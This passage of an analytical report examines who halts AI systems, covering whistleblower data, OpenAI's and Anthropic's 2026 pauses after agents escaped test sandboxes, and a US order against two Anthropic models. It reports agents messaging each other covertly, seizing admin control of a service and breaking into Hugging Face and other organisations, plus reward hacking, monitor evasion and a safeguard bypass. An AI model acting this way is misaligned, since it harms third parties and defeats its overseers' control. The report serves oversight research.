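| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

(The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases count, and the upper figure that they all do.)

AIWI's collection is smaller but more focused on AI. It covers six named people at AI and other large technology companies and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside their companies. One, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but is still unemployed. Three others have founded organisations to hold AI companies to account.

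All six cases led to some change at the company, but the company abandoned the system only in Poulson's. Krupski's reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, which Tesla carried out as a software update. After Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, Microsoft changed some of its safety features but did not withdraw it. This suggests that disclosure is more likely to get a system modified than stopped, though six cases are too few to establish that.

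Anonymous sources have raised concerns that bear more directly on who would halt a dangerous model. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. Six of the 16 anonymous disclosures concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. AIWI also reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents, and used it to look for the sources of leaks. Staff who know this may reasonably doubt they can stay anonymous.

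In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's official channel for raising concerns ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Almost all of the many whistleblowers the writer had worked with had raised a concern informally and then tried an official channel without success before they approached the press. Managers have often had several chances to act on the problem by the time a story appears.

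### The people who stayed silent

None of these collections can show how likely an employee is to speak up, because they include only people who did. The figure one would want is:

share who spoke up = people who spoke up ÷ everyone who knew

Beri and Baker count 30 people who spoke up, but they don't know how many others knew and kept quiet. If there was one silent colleague in each case, half of those who knew spoke up. With nine per case the share would be 10%, and with 99 it would be 1%. The dataset would look the same in all three situations. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to record what the whistleblowers' colleagues had done, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

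Without data on the colleagues who stayed silent, it is also hard to say what kind of person speaks up. The 87% figure does not show that moral conviction leads people to report wrongdoing. If 87% of the silent colleagues felt the same conviction, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not help predict who will report. The retaliation figures could be too low, because employees who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet, or too high, because famous cases may provoke more retaliation than ordinary ones.

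Success rates are probably too high for a similar reason. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, which couldn't have included a complaint that a manager ignored and no journalist heard about. Oelrich's survey of ordinary companies avoided much of this problem by asking everyone who had suspected serious wrongdoing whether they had reported it, and about 43% had. AIWI's survey of AI company staff could produce a comparable figure if enough people answer and it separates those who knew of a danger and told someone from those who told no one.

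## Pauses and withheld releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 because of risks from their models. Their published accounts show roughly who noticed a problem and what happened next. OpenAI also reported that it let a test continue and that the decision turned out badly, which companies rarely disclose.

### The warnings OpenAI had before the breach

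In the spring and summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well unreleased models could attack software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gave AI agents flawed programs to break into. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
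- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal software service to pass messages and to move through the network. On-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed that service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline.
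- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the evaluations with some fixes in place. Agents were back on the internet by early on 8 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, another alert led responders to investigate, and about five and a half hours later they began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they connected the runs to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public on 16 July.

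Rosenbacke and colleagues described engineers who saw odd traffic in May and didn't understand it until July. That account now looks incomplete, because the responders on 27 June had noticed the problem and identified its source but didn't judge it serious enough to stop the run. Their decision was less reckless than it looks in hindsight, since they apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.

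It's also unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI writes that they "advised", but doesn't say whom they advised or who would have made the decision.

A team saw the agents' messages in May, and responders saw them again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know the message board existed or what it meant. Some of those leaders might have been very willing to halt the tests, but that made no difference while they lacked the relevant facts.

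Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either. OpenAI interrupted the evaluations in early July, but the agents got out again about a day after the evaluations resumed. A stop helps only if it lasts until someone has fixed the problem, so the decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop. OpenAI doesn't name the person who approved the restart.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead of "could have". The stronger wording seems right. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but its responders had two weeks' notice and another team had more than six weeks'.

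After OpenAI decided to stop, the shutdown took more than a week. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, reported the related research models shut down by 23 July, and ended training of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI is now building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, which suggests that responders previously had no quick way to do so.

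### A rule for unexplained alerts

In August OpenAI made pausing the default when responders aren't sure whether an alert is real. Automated monitors now check the reasoning and actions of its more capable models during training and testing that involves tools. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern, so a pause should begin within about an hour of the flag.

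A person has to start this pause, although Nolan described it as automatic. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations when nobody responds to the alert.

The rule is sensible because a responder can be right that an alert is probably harmless and still be wrong to ignore it. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and the work continues, and *C* the loss from pausing. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever

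*p* × *L* > *C*

If pausing would lose $100,000 and a breach would do $50 million of damage (both figures are invented), responders should pause whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.2%. People on call may well ask whether the danger is likely, which is a much higher bar. Under the 30-minute rule, they don't have to make this calculation. The rule also makes a stop depend less on the courage of whoever is on duty, so that person's survey answers are less useful for predicting it.

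The rule may not have changed the decision on 27 June. The published version applies to the most severe alerts from the new monitoring system, and the June alert came from a network security tool. If the rule did cover alerts like that one, responders would have been expected to pause, because they had already established that the activity was real.

The monitors may also miss things, and the 30-minute clock doesn't start until there is an alert. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try. But OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security restrictions less often, so the overall risk may be lower.

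OpenAI still plans to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. One might have expected the company to settle such a basic question earlier, since it had already written a detailed safety framework.

### OpenAI's training pause and the hold on Astra

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. Work on existing products carried on. Smaller training runs later continued under stricter controls, but OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

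OpenAI then paused some internal work on Astra for a separate reason. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The pause applied to work that didn't yet meet new security requirements, and work that did could continue.

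OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches that level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI hasn't published what its internal safety group advised about Astra or how its leaders and board responded.

OpenAI never presented the delay as a decision about whether to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would eventually release Astra. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The public delay lasted 27 days from the first announcement.

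OpenAI ended the hold on the largest run on 28 August, and its explanation for ending it differs somewhat from its reason for continuing it. On 18 and 26 August, the company said it was gathering more evidence of alignment before proceeding. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted the run "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". It didn't state what evidence of alignment it had required or who judged that there was enough.

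The same post contains some evidence from tests OpenAI built to tempt models to attack surrounding systems when they were stuck on very hard ExploitGym tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't connect it to the decision to restart. The restarted run was also for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently.

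"Never" is more reassuring the more tests were run, but the post doesn't give the number. If a model makes no attempts in *n* independent tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 300 tests, that would be 1%. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in July, and 1% of them would be 12 agents.

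OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research but published no total. Experts told Forlini that investigating the breach probably took $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI also estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. The monitoring may eventually be a bigger sacrifice than the pause, because it is ongoing and the pause was a one-time loss of two weeks, or about 4% of a year.

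The delay held back an important product. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president called Astra a "generational leap" when it came out. The effect of holding the large training run is harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have been ready to start it.

### What Anthropic stopped before the July incidents

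Anthropic's stops began earlier than OpenAI's and were mostly less visible. In February, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, staff noticed signs of reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the task properly). The model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and adding excessive disclaimers to get rewards meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version.

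This was a small stop, but it came early, without an accident to prompt it. It was probably fairly easy to justify inside the company, because a model that games its training is a worse product as well as a less safe one. We would learn more about Anthropic's priorities from a stop that left it with a safer but less useful model.

Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The company had never done this before. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

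On 7 April Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited number of organisations for defensive security work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

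No published rule required Anthropic to limit the model's release. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, so it could have released the model more widely without breaking its own rules.

Outsiders can still gain access to a model whose release is restricted. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that a handful of outsiders had used the model through a contractor's system since its launch, and Anthropic said it was investigating. But a leak to a few people is presumably much less dangerous than general access. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, about two months after the restricted launch.

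Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These are the tasks and simulated settings in which models practise. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs were accidentally training models on their private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs.

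A freeze on changes doesn't necessarily stop training, and Anthropic doesn't say that all training stopped. The freeze still counts as a stop for the flagged environments, because models couldn't train in them until someone fixed them.

Some of Anthropic's reviewers made much the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call staff. They wrongly dismissed automated monitors' flags on flawed environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. At the end of August it said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

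Someone who reviews flags all day sees many that don't matter, and each one they uphold makes work for a colleague, which may lead them to dismiss some flags wrongly. Neither company has published how many flags its staff dismissed correctly, so we can't tell whether these reviewers were careless or made reasonable decisions with a predictable number of errors.

### How OpenAI's disclosure led to stops at Anthropic

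Anthropic also had security incidents that nobody had noticed. After OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its past evaluation runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after seeing signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

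Anthropic therefore took about three months to notice and less than a day to stop. OpenAI staff noticed within days of the first disallowed internet access, but the company took almost eight weeks to stop the tests for good. If staff at both companies had been surveyed on whether they would halt a test that had escaped its environment, nearly all would probably have given the same answer, and the results would not have revealed Anthropic's delay in noticing or OpenAI's delay in stopping.

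OpenAI's disclosure may have done a lot to speed up Anthropic's response. A few ambiguous transcripts look much more alarming when a rival has just admitted that its agents attacked another company. It is also easier to argue for a stop when everyone on staff has read the same news.

Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

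The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and its product teams had paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. But in this effort the company largely overlooked evaluations run by outside partners, where the July incidents took place.

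### The stops side by side

"Not published" in the table means that the company hasn't given the information in its main accounts of these events.

| Stop | Trigger | Who decided | Scope | Length | Cost | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: training rollback | Signs of reward hacking | Not published | One training run | Three days of training discarded | Three days of work and computing | None cited |
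| Anthropic, April: restricted release | Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws | The company; names not published | General release, but partners had access | About two months, until a safer version | Lost sales; amount not published | No, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April: freeze | Too many flawed training environments | Not published | Changes to production environments | About a month | Not published | None cited |
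| OpenAI, 5 July: service taken offline | A crash, then signs of a takeover | Incident responders | One internal service and the tests relying on it | About two days | Not published | None cited |
| OpenAI, 19 July: ExploitGym halted | Security alert | Incident responders | One evaluation, then the models involved | Still disabled in the August report | $4–15 million of computing for the investigation (outside estimate) | None cited |
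| Anthropic, 23 July: cyber evaluations halted | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own transcripts | Not published | All cyber evaluations | Resumed by 31 August | Not published | None cited |
| OpenAI, from July: training pause | Hugging Face breach | The company; names not published | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays"; no figure | Probably not |
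| OpenAI, until 28 August: hold on largest run | The breach and Astra's abilities | The company; names not published | One planned run | Start date not published; at most about six weeks after the breach came to light | Included in the "great cost" above | Perhaps, after 6 August |
| OpenAI, August: slowing of Astra | Possible Critical capability | The company, under its framework | Astra work below the new security standard, and release | 27 days to release; some work resumed earlier | Delay to its flagship model | Yes, at least in part |
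| Anthropic, summer: training pause | The July incidents | Not published | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Not published | None cited |

Most of these stops came after something had gone wrong. The main exceptions are the February rollback and the two decisions about a model's hacking abilities. All of the stops were partial, and as Axios put it, neither company "is stopping".

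### Whether OpenAI's rule made the difference

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it paused some training that summer. OpenAI still had a firm rule about Critical models, and it slowed Astra when the rule seemed to apply. A forecaster relying on published policies in March would have been right to expect a slowdown at OpenAI, but might well have wrongly expected none at Anthropic.

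The rule partly predicted OpenAI's slowdown. It specified in advance which finding would matter, and OpenAI acted within a day of reaching that finding, before it was certain that Astra was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required by the framework. In March, an outsider could not have predicted from Anthropic's policy that the company was about to withhold Mythos Preview.

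But OpenAI might well have slowed Astra without the rule. Its agents had broken into another company a few weeks earlier, and Altman was already talking about a training pause by 29 July, more than a week before the Critical finding. The two-week pause therefore had another cause, most likely the breach. If the breach led OpenAI to pause several models, it probably would also have made the company careful with the most dangerous one.

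The rule also let OpenAI's leaders decide when the safeguards were good enough, and they released Astra less than four weeks after announcing the concern. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release for longer without a rule requiring it. The two delays aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had several more months to learn from other companies' safeguards, but they provide no evidence that a stop lasts longer when a policy requires it.

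Anthropic's old promise was to halt for as long as it took to build adequate safeguards, which the company's leaders had feared could take years. Its summer pause lasted several weeks and applied to some training environments. That is much easier to accept, so the pause doesn't show that the promise was unnecessary. Nothing that happened at either company in the summer of 2026 tested whether it would give up its competitive position to avoid a risk.

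Anthropic published the version of its policy without the old promise on 24 February, the same day it first made Mythos Preview available for internal use. There is no evidence that one led to the other, and Anthropic went on to treat the model cautiously. But the timing is still uncomfortable, because the company gave up the strict rule just as it was getting a model that outsiders would have wanted the rule to cover.

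OpenAI's rule may not last in its present form either. On 18 August, while the largest run was still on hold, the company said it was rewriting its framework because models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drafted in 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The new version could be stricter, and OpenAI says it wants a broader approach. But the threshold that worked as a predictor in August might not exist for the next model.

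Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. That seems right for forecasting, because ad hoc pauses show that a company is sometimes willing to stop but give outsiders little idea of what would make it stop next time. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, so a short, well-publicised pause may have helped them with investors.

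### What the companies' own accounts can show

The most believable parts of these accounts are the ones that embarrass the companies. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the advice of 27 June, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent reviewers who dismissed correct warnings. Hugging Face's announcement also confirms that the break-in became public before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

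The companies' accounts of their own good decisions deserve more caution. Anthropic described its February rollback and April freeze in a post on 31 August, nearly two weeks after OpenAI announced its own pause. These accounts may be accurate, but companies can choose which stops to describe and when, and they may never mention a proposal to stop that managers rejected. A count of announced pauses therefore can't show how often a company stops when its staff find a serious problem.

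Outside reviewers saw only part of what happened at OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI made no unacknowledged redactions that mattered to their conclusions. A reader pointed out in the discussion of the report that the researchers had planned to spend two days there and that OpenAI invited them back twice.

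But OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and their subject was the agents' behaviour. The May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the response of 5 July all came earlier. The public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions, which *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises for leaving out employees' reasoning. On-call staff thought the run could continue, but we don't know whether they misread the danger, worried about delaying colleagues, or assumed that someone more senior would step in, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

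Some of this may still become public. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Messages from the night of 27 June would be better evidence of how people decide whether to stop an AI system than anything either company has published.

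## Who ended other AI systems, and why

Researchers have collected cases of simple chatbots, fraud detectors, policing software and other AI systems that were ended, and identified why. These systems are more ordinary than OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models, and few could have caused a catastrophe. But the cases include decisions by managers, customers, courts and regulators to end a system, as well as some projects that nobody ended even though a practitioner thought someone should.

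### Projects that organisations abandoned

Chappidi and Singh found sharply different reasons for ending AI systems in their incident repository than in their practitioner survey. They searched for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the repository's notes on how organisations had responded, and found 143 entries. They dropped 52 of these, for example because the entry didn't concern an AI system or the organisation had only updated its system or brought it back.

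| Reason (a case can have several) | 91 repository cases | 12 abandoned projects in the survey | 5 projects that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback or protest from users, experts and others | 45–48 | 5–6 | 2 |
| Law and regulation | 37–38 | 1–2 | 0 |
| Difficulties in development | 23–26 | 11–12 | 3 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Priorities and support inside the organisation | 3–10 | 7–8 | 1 |

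(The ranges reflect small differences between counts within the paper. For the projects that continued, these are the respondent's reasons for thinking they should have ended.)

Ethical concerns played a smaller part in ending AI systems in the survey than the repository cases suggest. Only three of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey involved an ethical concern, and all three also had development problems. Timing explains some of the difference. About 85% of the repository cases ended after deployment, when outsiders could see the harm, but only one of the 12 surveyed projects had reached deployment. Four ended while the team was still working out what problem the system should solve.

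An organisation's public explanation may also be incomplete. Stanford took its language model Alpaca offline after critics complained that it produced misinformation, but the university spokesperson's statement mentioned only the cost of running the model.

The survey included a question about who took part in each decision, but the published results don't break down the answers by role. The detailed reasons offer some clues about who was involved. In five of the 12 projects, respondents said that leaders hadn't supported the work enough, and in two they said that customers didn't want it. One researcher wrote that the team had realised a colleague's preferred method wasn't rigorous. None of the published reasons involves staff refusing to build something. Most respondents also reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead.

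Many projects seem to end because their leaders lose interest. Ending a project for that reason is much easier for a manager than halting a system that works and sells well but might be dangerous.

### Projects that continued against a practitioner's judgement

The five projects that continued are more relevant to unsafe AI, because in each of them somebody close to the work thought it should end and it didn't:

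- A language model summarised press coverage of Congress and policy. The respondent cited development problems.
- A system predicted software bugs from troubleshooting logs. The respondent cited a lack of resources.
- A language model helped to manage security vulnerabilities. The respondent cited development problems, resources, feedback and the organisation's priorities.
- A system extracted details from leases. The respondent cited feedback from others.
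- A system detected outbreaks of disease. The respondent cited development problems and a lack of resources.

Nobody cited an ethical or legal concern, so these respondents apparently thought the projects were bad ideas rather than dangerous. The two can overlap, since an outbreak detector that doesn't work could lead to deaths.

In the lease project, the respondent had warned that the model might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Chappidi and Singh describe no such warning in the other four projects. Managers may have overruled those respondents too, or the respondents may have kept their doubts to themselves. Asking respondents in a survey whether they told anyone, and what response they got, could distinguish these two problems, which have quite different remedies.

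Organisations abandoned all three projects in which a respondent raised an ethical concern. Three cases are too few to show that such concerns are unusually effective, and the development problems might have ended those projects anyway.

### How campaigns against deployed systems end

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to get rid of a harmful algorithm, 24 of which had succeeded. They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. Somebody discovers the system or its harm, critics gather evidence, and then they publicise it. The owner responds, and either the owner or an authority decides whether to repair, keep or end the system. In the aftermath, the owner may compensate people or reverse past decisions.

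Owners often start by denying the problem. When an Instagram user posted about harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an association vice president accused her of lying. After an outcry, the vice president retracted the comment and the association abandoned the chatbot.

In most of the successful campaigns, the owner chose to give up the system, and few owners publicly explained why. Press coverage often seems to have influenced the decision. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to halt the pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story, and one of the state's senators had contacted the department in between.

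Consumer products were shut down faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them, and stand-alone chatbots were easier to shut down than algorithms that other processes depended on. A frontier model is a consumer product, but much other software depends on it, so the two patterns lead to opposite predictions. Neither helps much in predicting what will happen to a model still in training, because it has no users to complain.

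An abandoned system can also return. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the PredPol crime-prediction software, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica and continued to sell to other police departments.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) shows governments' own reasons more clearly. It found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned.

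| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

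The counts add up to 147, or more than two factors per system, so the 24 cases that involved the press can't be attributed to the press alone. The most common factor was officials' doubt that the system did its job. This fits the survey of practitioners, where development problems also ranked first.

In 31 of the 61 cases, the system ended only after it was in use. Of these, 18 followed a government review or legal challenge, and 17 involved critical media coverage. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, in places that may never have used the technology. Such bans are easier to pass because no agency has to give up something it relies on.

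### Earlier stops by courts and regulators

Courts can end a system whose owner wants to keep it, but they are slow. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that a government system for detecting benefit fraud violated the right to privacy. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care hours, and ending its use took about three years and a court ruling. Johnson and colleagues report that lawyers in a similar case in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. They also found that every ending imposed by a court or an executive agency took much longer than the voluntary ones.

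Regulators have also acted against individual companies. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition. Redden and colleagues recount that Clearview AI stopped offering its facial recognition service in Canada in 2020 in response to a joint investigation by privacy commissioners.

A regulator can act much faster if a company needs its permission to operate. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state could do this without proving in court that the cars were unlawful. AI developers in the United States didn't need a permit to release a model, and before June 2026 the government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

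### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of this almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon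 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Either way, Anthropic left the models up until it received a legal order.

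That order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

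The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took Fable offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected on three grounds:

- The bypass was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.
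- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".
- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. An administration official replied that the company knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. But Anthropic had said publicly at launch that no safeguard was perfect, so the same complaint would apply to any developer.

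### Whether the order stopped something unsafe

The published evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

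The government may have been worried about more than this bypass. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A bypass that looked harmless to a security engineer could still have been enough to make officials act if they no longer trusted the company.

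The administration's public dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models may also have influenced the decision, though Sacks denied any connection. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global (2026)). The government hasn't published its evaluation, and it issued the order a day after Jassy's call, so outsiders can't tell how much evaluation it did first.

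Lutnick's legal authority was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, isn't an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

This case shows why a stop should not automatically count as a success. If the models were no more dangerous than others on the market, the order took a useful product from its users for little benefit, but if officials were right about who might get access, it may have prevented serious harm. A forecaster could have predicted the stop correctly without knowing whether the system was unsafe.

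### How access returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. It initially wanted to show that it had already fixed the problem, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, and the National Security Agency judged the changes inadequate. Those details come from a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use on 1 July, about 19 days after it went offline.

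Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. The next developer therefore doesn't know how to get such an order lifted.

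The order may influence companies that never receive one themselves. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer initially released its new model to only a small group of partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. Future releases may be delayed or limited without a formal order, and it will be hard to tell whether the developer or the government made the decision.

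### Who noticed and who decided

The people who noticed a problem were often not the people who could end the system.

| Who | How they helped to end systems | Example | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dropping their own project, or persuading someone senior | A research team gave up on a method that wasn't rigorous | Before deployment |
| Executives and agency heads | Withdrawing support or switching the system off | Oregon's child-maltreatment tool | Two weeks after a news story |
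| Customers and users | Not using the system, or complaining in public | Three surveyed projects with low use in pilots | Two of the three before deployment |
| Courts | Ruling the system unlawful | Arkansas's home-care algorithm | About three years |
| Regulators | Bans, permits and export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A day after Amazon's warning to officials |
| Press | Prompting someone else to act | The Associated Press story about Oregon | – |

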